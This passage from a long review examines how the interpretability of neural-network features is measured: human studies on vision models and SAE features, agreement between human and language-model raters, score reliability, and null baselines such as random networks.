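*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the same task to nine networks and 767 units, and collected more than 130,000 responses. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network. The newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old.

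For two of the networks, the team then made the task slightly harder by choosing new images with less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell close to chance. Units that people understood well in the easy version did not necessarily stay among the best understood. A score based on extreme examples is therefore weak evidence about the rest of a unit's behaviour.

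Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. They published the participants' responses partly so that others could develop automated measures that match human judgment.

### Right answers without understanding

Participants can do well on the forced-choice task without knowing what activates a unit. Suppose the weakly activating references all show corn, and so does one of the two new images. A participant can rule that image out and choose the other.

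Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They repeated the task for two of the networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry little information about what activates it. If the task measured only understanding, accuracy should have been 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance. The table compares these baselines with accuracy in the original experiment.

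| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with informative references | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over the baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 had the higher score in the original experiment, but ViT-B/32 gained more over its own baseline. Colin and colleagues conclude that correcting for the baseline reverses the ranking.

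The reversal depends on how the correction works. If participants recognise the unit in some trials and answer by elimination in the rest, the share of trials in which they recognise it is the gain divided by the largest possible gain. That maximum is 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32, and by this measure the two networks are nearly equal. Either way, the original three-point lead is not evidence that people understand ResNet-50 better.

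*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, includes a baseline in its definition of an explanation's usefulness:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies this to people's predictions of how a model will behave. For the image task, the result depends on what "no explanation" means. Accuracy fell to about 50% when Borowski and colleagues removed every reference image, but was as high as 60% when Colin and colleagues left the weakly activating images in place. The second baseline is better for testing whether people know what activates a unit. Knowing what a unit doesn't respond to is arguably part of understanding it too, but if the score includes that knowledge, people might understand two networks with the same score in quite different ways.

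### Pointing at features and naming them

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They used them to compare six vision transformers, which are image models with the same basic architecture as current language models. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone.

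The team trained an SAE on each model. To choose comparable features, they took the three that contributed most to a classifier's label for each of 559 images. Participants learned about a feature from a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

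The first task measures localizability, or whether people can predict where a feature will be active. Participants saw a new image and clicked where they expected the feature to be. The score depends on how the activity at that point compares with the rest of the image. Let p be the percentile of the clicked point in the heatmap, and m the percentile of the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / m if p is below m, and
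s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise.

If the average activity is at the 70th percentile and someone clicks a point at the 85th, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click on a point of average activity always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicks spread evenly over this image would average only 0.4, because 70% of it has below-average activity. The scale therefore somewhat penalizes features whose activity is concentrated in a small area.

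The second task measures semanticity, or whether people can say what a feature represents. Participants wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how similar a description is to the parts of the nine photographs where the feature is most active, measured with a version of CLIP that places text and images in one space. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives each model's results, with localizability multiplied by 100.

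| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B is the fairest comparison for the foundation models because it is about the same size, and it beat all four of them on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are larger than they look because the scale is narrow. Unrelated text and images score about 0.19, and the highest scores are about 0.35.

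ViT-B's advantage held up in several checks. Because plausibility depends on one vision-language model's scores for the descriptions, the team repeated the scoring with six others, and ViT-B beat every foundation model each time. ViT-B also kept the highest localizability when the team made the heatmaps with a different method, but ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP. The evidence that supervised models are more interpretable therefore comes mostly from one model, ViT-B.

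The study also tested whether unstable features affected the results, by training a second SAE on each model with a different random seed. Between 50% and 84% of features had a counterpart in the second SAE, under a fairly loose matching rule. Keeping only those features changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points. DINOv2 had the most stable features and the lowest localizability, so people can't necessarily locate the features that reappear across runs.

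People may still score well on the new tasks without understanding the feature. The instructions warned that the target was not always the main object in the image, but a participant who always clicked on the main object would still do well on any model whose features mostly coincide with objects. The correction for chance doesn't remove this advantage. A control with uninformative references, like the one that exposed the problem with forced choice, would show how large the advantage is.

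### What went with a high score

Confidence was a poor guide to how well people understood a feature. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features. The mismatch between confidence and understanding is a reason to be wary of rubrics that give credit for confidence.

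The foundation models classified images better but had lower human interpretability scores, and human scores showed no statistically significant correlation with performance on any of three vision tasks. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation across six has to exceed about 0.8 in size to be statistically significant. The correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing images into labelled regions was −0.77, which would be a severe trade-off if it held for vision models in general. The data neither show nor rule out that more capable models are less interpretable. They are evidence against the idea that interpretability will improve as a by-product of capability, and Zimmermann and colleagues reached the same view with different networks.

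Locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image, was the best predictor of human scores. Colin and colleagues measured it with

H = (√n − L₁/L₂) / (√n − 1),

where n is the number of pixels in the heatmap, L₁ is the sum of their values and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a heatmap of four pixels, H is 1 if one pixel has all the activity and 0 if all four have equal amounts. Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

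Localizability and the click scores both rely on heatmaps made by the same method, though of different images, so their correlation might be an artefact. However, the scoring penalizes concentrated features, which should have weakened the correlation. Agreement between participants is also a useful check because it compares only their words. A simple explanation for the correlation is that people find it easier to point at and name a small active area than to work out what the highlighted regions of a diffuse one have in common.

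Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern but found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood it. The two results may be compatible, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units, while Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models. People doing the forced-choice task also never have to identify where in an image a unit is active.

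Human scores were also higher for models that group things as people do at a coarse level, such as by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. On one dataset of human similarity judgments, this alignment correlated at about 0.85 with all three measures. On a second, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant. Agreement with people about fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly are, did not predict the scores. If the coarse pattern holds up, features are easier to interpret when the model's categories resemble ours, which is relevant to whether the criterion is biased toward human concepts.

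### Agreement between people and language models

Paulo and Belrose compared human and machine scores on 56 SAE features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They did the human intruder-detection trials themselves, 10 to 20 for most features. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations.

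The table shows how four machine scores for the same features correlated with the human results. The second column compares the machine scores with one another.

| Machine score | Correlation with human intruder detection | Correlation with intruder detection by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.84 | |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.59 |
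| Example embedding | 0.48 | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.50 means detection scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the human scores. With 56 features, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.27 and 0.67. For intruder detection by a language model, the corresponding range is about 0.74 to 0.90.

Only the first row compares people and a language model on the same task, so these results don't show that language models judge like people on one task and unlike them on another. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences between the tasks. A bad description can lower a feature's detection score, but it can't affect intruder detection. Even when a language model does the intruder task, its results have a correlation of only 0.59 with detection, as the second column shows. Nobody in this study did detection by hand, so we don't know how closely people and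 language models would agree on that task.

The agreement on intruder detection is close to that between two people. On a smaller set of 40 features, the correlation between two human raters' scores was 0.87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model in the table, had correlations of 0.86 with one rater and 0.69 with the other. These figures are rough because each rater saw only three to five trials per feature. The raters had also designed the test, so other people might find it harder.

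Four of the larger language models agreed more with one another (correlations of 0.85 to 0.91) than with people (0.77 to 0.84). The models may share habits of judgment that people lack, but the gap could also come from noise, because the human scores rest on far fewer trials. If someone finds the intruder 65% of the time, a score from 15 trials has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the 100 trials that each language model completed. Noise of that size would lower the correlations with people even if people and models judged in the same way.

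People usually found features more interpretable than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose welcomed this as a sign that language models weren't picking up convoluted patterns that people can't see. The result also means the test is unlikely to reveal regular patterns that are unfamiliar to people, if a decomposition contains any.

### What agreement can establish

High agreement between human and machine scores justifies using a language model as a cheap substitute for a person on the same task, with similar features. The history of topic models shows why the features should be similar. After *Reading Tea Leaves*, researchers adopted an automated measure of coherence, which gives a topic a high score if its top words often appear near each other in a large collection of text. The measure had correlated well with human judgments of the topic models of the time, and researchers kept using it when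 they moved to neural topic models.

In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) tested whether automated coherence scores still agreed with human judgments. They reviewed forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed better coherence but none of which included a systematic human evaluation. They then compared two neural models with an older one. One of the neural models had clearly the best automated score. People were also better at picking out the word that didn't belong in that model's topics (word intrusion), but they rated the older model's topics higher.

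Across individual topics, automated and human scores had statistically significant correlations of between 0.17 and 0.48, depending on the task and the text used to compute the automated measure. Even with the best automated measure, about a fifth of the significant differences between two sets of topics did not appear in the human scores. A measure can therefore agree with people to some extent about individual topics and still be unreliable for choosing between models. The correlations in Paulo and Belrose's study are higher, but they also compare individual features, all from one SAE design on one small language model.

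Agreement between people and language models also doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Language models learn from human writing, so they may recognise much the same categories as we do and miss the same patterns. If a feature follows a rule that neither can recognise, both will give it a low score, which will raise the correlation between their scores.

People sometimes fail to recognise coherent patterns in topic models. One topic contained words such as "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", and another contained "condolences", "mourns" and "esteemed". These correspond to property listings and death notices, both common in the New York Times, but only 23% of participants found the intruder in either topic, little better than guessing. Scores also depended on whether participants knew the words. They knew them only about 70% of the time for the winning neural model's topics, compared with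 over 90% for the other two models, and the neural model's scores rose when Hoyle and colleagues left out the people who didn't know the words.

We can therefore learn more from a high score on intruder detection than from a low one. The feature's real activity determines the right answer, so people who consistently find the intruder must have noticed something that goes with that activity, whatever the network uses the feature for. If they fail, the feature may have no pattern, or it may have one they don't know. A language model's failure on the same features doesn't help distinguish these cases unless the model knows patterns that people don't.

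## Do the scores rank rival decompositions reliably?

A score can help us choose between decompositions only if it ranks them the same way when irrelevant details of the test change. Suppose decomposition A averages 0.80 and decomposition B averages 0.75 on one sample of text, but the order reverses on another sample from the same source. Then the scores give us no reason to prefer A or B.

### Reliability and validity

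A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what we want it to. Counting the letters in a feature's description would be a perfectly reliable measure of interpretability, but not a valid one. But an unreliable score can't be very valid, because noise limits how strongly it can correlate with anything else.

Researchers often express reliability as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC),

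ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

Here σ²_between is the variance of the stable differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance in one feature's score when the test is repeated. Suppose the stable differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. If each feature's score fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.01/0.0125 = 0.8. If it fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.20, the ICC is 0.2, and the score's correlation with any other property of the features could be at most √0.2 ≈ 0.45.

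### Repeating the test with small changes

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured the reliability of four scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) on SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus, or collection of text (four corpora, including web pages, Wikipedia and computer code)
- the random draw of ten passages from the 100 that activate a feature most (five draws)
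- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases).

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second. The team used the convention that values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
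| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection were reliable when only the wording changed, and detection was also fairly reliable across explainers. No score was reliable across random draws. (ICC estimates can fall slightly below zero when the true value is close to zero.) Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, but its average scores were 0.51 to 0.57, barely above chance, so there was little difference between features to detect.

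For one Pythia feature, the simulation score depended heavily on which passages were drawn. The explainer described the feature in almost the same words on all five draws, as algebraic equations and similar mathematical expressions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that an explainer's descriptions are consistent therefore can't replace repeating the whole test.

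Rankings of features changed too. On Pythia, the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw shared fewer than one feature, on average, with the top ten on another draw, which is about what random selection would give. Detection scores did slightly better, with an overlap of about one feature, compared with about nine when only the wording changed. The ten "most interpretable" features from a single run therefore mostly reflect the draw.

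Changes between corpora are harder to interpret. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a feature may score differently on Wikipedia because it is specialised for another kind of text. One feature's description mentioned bacteria and disease on three of the corpora, but computer viruses on the code. Its simulation score stayed fairly high on all four, so it may represent a broader idea of infection. However, the team also found poor reliability between two corpora of general web text, where specialisation is a less convincing explanation.

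### Noise that averaging can and can't remove

Some of the unreliability comes from small tests. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating passages per feature, so changing one judgment moved a score by 0.05, about the standard deviation between features in the draw experiment. With so few possible scores, many features must also tie, which makes a top-ten list partly arbitrary.

Repeating the test and averaging the results would help. If one draw has reliability r, the average of k independent draws has reliability

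r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For detection on Pythia, where r is 0.18, it would take about 14 draws to reach 0.75. On Apertus it would take about 40. This is feasible for a few important features, but would require a lot of scoring for a dictionary of 65,000.

The simulation scores remained unstable even when averaged over many features, which should remove random noise. The average over roughly 240 Pythia features ranged from −0.12 on one draw to 0.52 on another. If the noise were independent from feature to feature, each average would have a standard error of only about 0.02. The five averages also had the same order on Apertus, a different model with a different SAE, which would happen by chance one time in 120. Purity showed the same kind of match between the models.

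The draws therefore seem to have differed systematically. Perhaps the same random seed picked passages at the same ranks in every feature's list. Testing more features would not remove a shift that affects all of them. The shift also lowers the ICC, because it counts as variation within each feature. But it can't explain the changes in the top-ten lists, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

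### Does the test matter more than the SAE?

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE architectures: the original design, which uses a sparsity penalty; BatchTopK, which keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of inputs; and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones so that each can reconstruct activations by itself. They then estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each source.

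| Source of variance | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% | 39% | 60% | 46% |
| Random draw | 50% | 47% | 20% | 17% |
| Explainer | 5% | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Wording | 4% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Architecture | 2% | 3% | 1% | 15% |

For fuzzing and purity, the architecture's share was at most 1%. These percentages probably exaggerate how much the test matters to anyone comparing average scores. On Pythia, average detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across corpora and from 0.657 to 0.678 across architectures. Ranges that similar could hardly produce shares of 60% and 1%, so the corpus share evidently includes changes in the scores of individual features. Such changes can't be measured between architectures, because their features don't correspond one to one.

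The averages still give little reason to prefer one architecture over another. On Apertus, BatchTopK scored higher than Matryoshka on detection (0.700 to 0.619) but lower on simulation (0.508 to 0.675). The team describes all the differences between architectures on Apertus as small, but I calculate from their averages and standard deviations that the detection gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is medium to large on the usual scale for effect sizes.

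But the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.617 in the explainer experiment, which used the same corpus and explainer. The gap may therefore reflect which features qualified for each experiment rather than the architecture.

These results come from one scorer and one layer of each model, and the team doesn't claim that they hold more widely. The team recommends repeating a test on several random draws before interpreting a difference. They also recommend treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap between top features is less than twice what chance would predict.

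### The score in SAEBench

SAEBench, the standard benchmark for SAEs, uses a larger test. Its autointerpretability score uses a form of detection and averages the results over 1,000 randomly chosen features. Chanin (2026) audited this score and five other SAEBench measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

Chanin first ran the benchmark five times on one SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and changed only the random seed. The autointerpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 and Llama, gave similar standard deviations. If researchers run the test once on each of two SAEs, the smallest difference they can trust at the 95% level is

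t × s × √2 = 2.78 × 0.004 × √2 ≈ 0.016,

where s is the standard deviation and t allows for having estimated it from only five runs. By the same method, five runs per SAE would reduce the threshold to about 0.006.

The average score can be this stable even if the scores for individual features are very noisy. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, the average of 1,000 would have a standard error of 0.004. When Chanin tested the same 1,000 features each time, the standard deviation of the average fell to 0.002, so much of the noise came from the choice of features.

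Repeating a test on one SAE can't show whether the score identifies better SAEs. Chanin therefore trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features and checked whether benchmark scores rose as the SAEs recovered those features more accurately. The autointerpretability score couldn't be checked this way because synthetic activations come with no text for a language model to describe, so the audit provides no evidence that the score tracks the recovery of true features.

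In another experiment, Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each feature kept its pattern of activity but received another feature's direction. The autointerpretability score was 0.790 both before and after. In the coloured-shapes example, this is like swapping the directions for "blue" and "square". The descriptions still predict when each feature is active, but the dictionary no longer reconstructs the activations correctly. The score therefore evaluates only the features' patterns of activity, and researchers need other tests for the directions.

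### Telling SAEs apart

Chanin next tested whether the score could distinguish between real SAEs, using checkpoints saved during training. The first group contained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with either 50 or 100 active features per input. Their autointerpretability scores rose during training, as a measure of quality should. The differences between the four SAEs were 1.8 times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints. For reconstruction error, the ratio was 14.2.

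If the differences and the fluctuations both follow normal distributions, a ratio of 1.8 means that one checkpoint would put a random pair of SAEs in the right order about 84% of the time. Chanin concludes that choosing a winner from one checkpoint would be roughly a coin flip for measures with ratios this low, which seems too pessimistic here. However, Chanin trained each of these SAEs with only one seed, so a stable difference between two of them could come from the seed rather than the design.

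To address this problem, the second group used three training seeds for each of four Matryoshka variants, which differed in one training setting. Choosing among such variants is closer to the choice SAE designers usually face. The variant accounted for 16% of the variance in the autointerpretability score, the training seed for 11%, and changes between checkpoints for 72%. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 10% about 2% of the time, so Chanin treats 16% as weak evidence of a real difference. Two different variants came first across the three seeds.

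The autointerpretability score did better than many of the alternatives. Its rankings of the four variants had an average correlation of 0.67 between seeds, while several other measures had correlations around zero. Some of the variance between checkpoints reflects real improvement during training. Chanin lists the score among those worth reporting by default and recommends abandoning two other measures.

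### Blinded comparisons by people

Before these audits, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had used human ratings to compare two SAE designs. Their 2024 paper, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a design that separates detecting whether a feature is active from estimating its strength. It needed about half as many active features as the older design for similar reconstruction. In a small double-blind study, expert raters found the two designs' features similarly interpretable, but the team couldn't determine conclusively whether one was better.

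A few months later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE in *Jumping Ahead*. It sets a feature's strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. They used human ratings and automated scores to compare randomly chosen features from JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, and again found them similarly interpretable across the three types.

Both teams used interpretability to check that better reconstruction had not made the features harder to understand. This is less demanding than choosing between designs, but the test must still be large enough to detect a loss of interpretability. If raters could understand 70% of one design's features and 60% of another's, a study would need about 350 features from each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small study that finds no difference can rule out a very large loss, but not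 a moderate one.

Random sampling can also miss features that matter a lot. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these features tended to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000, or at most about 79 features, so a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain one or none. But 79 such features would make up at least about eight of the active features on an average token. Two SAEs could therefore have the same average score even if one relied much more on features that are hard to interpret.

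### Which comparisons survive

Defenders of the scores can reply that comparing whole decompositions doesn't require every feature's score to be reliable. Averages over many features are much more stable, and a fixed protocol removes many of the differences between tests. Chanin's results support this reply when the SAEs differ substantially. The benchmark's measures gave broadly similar rankings of the first group of SAEs, with an average correlation of 0.44, but the average fell to 0.08 for the similar Matryoshka variants.

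Two Gemma 2 2B SAEs from the same layer, with about 65,000 and 16,000 features, had average interpretability scores of 0.839 and 0.820 over five runs each. The gap of 0.019 is several times larger than reseeding could plausibly explain. This one pair doesn't show that larger dictionaries are generally more interpretable, and Puri and colleagues found lower scores for larger dictionaries with their own measures. A ranking that is reliable under one protocol can therefore change under another.

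A gap of 0.01 between single runs on SAEBench is within the noise. A somewhat larger gap between two similar designs is also within the noise if researchers trained each design only once, because another training seed might reverse it. Scores from different papers are even harder to compare, since changing the corpus alone moved average detection scores on Pythia by up to 0.033. Rankings of individual features are the least reliable, and need many repeated draws before researchers use them to choose which features to study.

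## Does a high score show that the features belong to the model?

Even a perfectly reliable score can be high for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. A feature that tracks a recurring word or topic in the text is easy to describe whether or not the network uses it. A high score is therefore evidence of learned structure only if it would be less likely without that structure.

### How much a high score should change our minds

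Let L be the hypothesis that a feature reflects structure the network learned in training, and let S be the observation that the feature gets a high score. Bayes' theorem gives

P(L | S) / P(not L | S) = [P(L) / P(not L)] × [P(S | L) / P(S | not L)].

The last term is the likelihood ratio, the number we multiply our odds on L by after seeing the score. The table starts from even odds and uses invented pass rates.

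| Pass rate with learned structure | Pass rate without it | Likelihood ratio | Belief in L after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |

The two rows differ only in the second column, but scoring a trained network can at best give us the first.

Testing more features doesn't solve this problem. With a few thousand features, we could easily show that pass rates of 90% and 85% differ, and so that training had some effect. But if training left the baseline's features in place and added a few more, only 5 in every 90 passing features would pass because of training, and we would not know which ones.

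Researchers estimate the second column with a null baseline, which is a network or decomposition whose learned structure they have removed or restricted. They score it the same way as the real one. The idea comes from earlier sanity checks of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a network's output.

### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset used to study it. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an older language model from Google, and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from a collection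 of novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have had a clear and confident explanation of the neuron that did not fit the others.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained a neuron's top sentences, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, and some contained sentences drawn at random.

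| How the team chose the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 14% | 38% |

A pattern is good evidence that the activations have some structure, with a likelihood ratio of 5.7 relative to randomly drawn sentences, but it is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit, because the ratio relative to random directions is slightly below 1. The last row also shows that people readily see patterns, since a single annotator would have found one in about a third of the randomly drawn sets.

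Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the neighbours at the extreme differ between datasets. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

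Some directions did have a more stable meaning. The team tracked how often particular words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. For about 6% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose steadily in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, or fell steadily in both. That is roughly twice what we would expect if the trends in the two datasets were unrelated, given how common they were in each. The illusion therefore doesn't rule out directions with a general meaning, but a pattern in one dataset's top examples is not enough to identify them.

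### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Random directions in BERT are a baseline for a single unit, but BERT itself was fully trained, so they can't show whether scores depend on training. That requires scoring an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) did this with SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens.

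| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Initialisation | Pythia's random starting values | Pythia's random starting values |
| Randomised with embeddings | Random, matched to the trained values | Random, matched to the trained values |
| Randomised except embeddings | Learned | Random, matched to the trained values |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

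"Matched" means the random numbers had the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix they replaced. Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on each version, mostly with 100 million tokens of text. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, which tests whether a scorer can recognise correctly highlighted tokens.

In the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained networks narrowed in larger models. The random networks' reconstruction measures were also closer to the trained network's than to the control's. The pattern held when the team used detection instead of fuzzing, and when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text.

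The noise control shows that the scorer doesn't give everything a high score. This control keeps all of the trained weights but gives a token a different vector each time it occurs, so the network receives almost no information about the text. The random networks are untrained, or have only trained embeddings, but they represent the same token consistently, and this consistency seems to be enough for a high score.

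The scores are also a poor guide to how much of a network's activity an SAE captures. On the one-billion-parameter model, the team trained a very small SAE with four active features per input. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE did, but its autointerpretability scores were similar.

Overlapping curves do not prove that the scores are equal. The experiment covers only one family of models, and the team repeated it with several random seeds only on the smallest model. Each average is taken over 100 features. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, two averages could easily differ by 0.04 through sampling alone, so a real gap of that size could go unnoticed. But a gap that small would mean a likelihood ratio close to 1, unless it came from a few features that scored very differently.

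### Single-token features

The averages hide a large difference in what the features respond to. Some features in the untrained and randomised networks responded to a spelling regardless of its meaning. In the 6.9-billion-parameter network at initialisation, one feature was active on the token "trainers", and its top passages were about tennis coaches, medical simulators and a brand of running shoes. Another was active on "papers", including sandpaper and the documents a driver needs. In a randomised network, a feature for "Stark" was active on the town of Starkville and on the Marvel character Tony Stark.

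Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens,

entropy = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top passages. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. If its activation were spread equally over four tokens, the entropy would be 2 with logarithms to base 2.

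In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. But entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because the noise control had consistently high entropy and its features made no sense. The two measures are more informative together: in the random networks, features that responded to many tokens tended to have low scores, while the trained network had some features with both high entropy and a high score.

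A high score is therefore stronger evidence for some features than for others. Single-token features score well with or without training, so their scores are almost no evidence of what the network has learned. A high-scoring feature that is active on many different words but still fits one description is much better evidence, since the random networks rarely produced one. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness. A polysemantic feature also has high entropy, and a single-token feature may still be useful to a trained network.

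Defenders of SAEs point out that part of the result comes from the scoring procedure. "Active on the word *papers*" is about the easiest description for a language model to write or apply, and random passages seldom contain the word, so the scorer has few chances to make a mistake. Adding near misses would make the test harder for a description that is too broad, but it wouldn't and shouldn't lower the score of an accurate description of a single-token feature.

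In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a random version of their one-layer model. Many of its features responded to single tokens, and the team couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest. Heap and colleagues report that autointerpretability scores distinguished the trained and random models well in that study. They reconcile this with their own results by noting that small random models also scored relatively low in their experiments.

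They also cite a study of networks trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They attribute this to a difference between chess and language. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, so even a random network passes on something sparse and meaningful. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be sparse in the record of a game, so a network may have to compute it before an SAE can find it. If this is right, the scores are least informative about what a network has learned when it is trained on language, which is where researchers use them most.

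### SAEs with random parts

A null baseline can also keep the trained network and restrict the SAE, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They also tested SAEs on synthetic activations, where they knew the right answer.

Each synthetic activation was a 100-dimensional sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200 random directions. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and were set to use about 20 at once. In the simplest version, every true feature was equally common. Three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the features.

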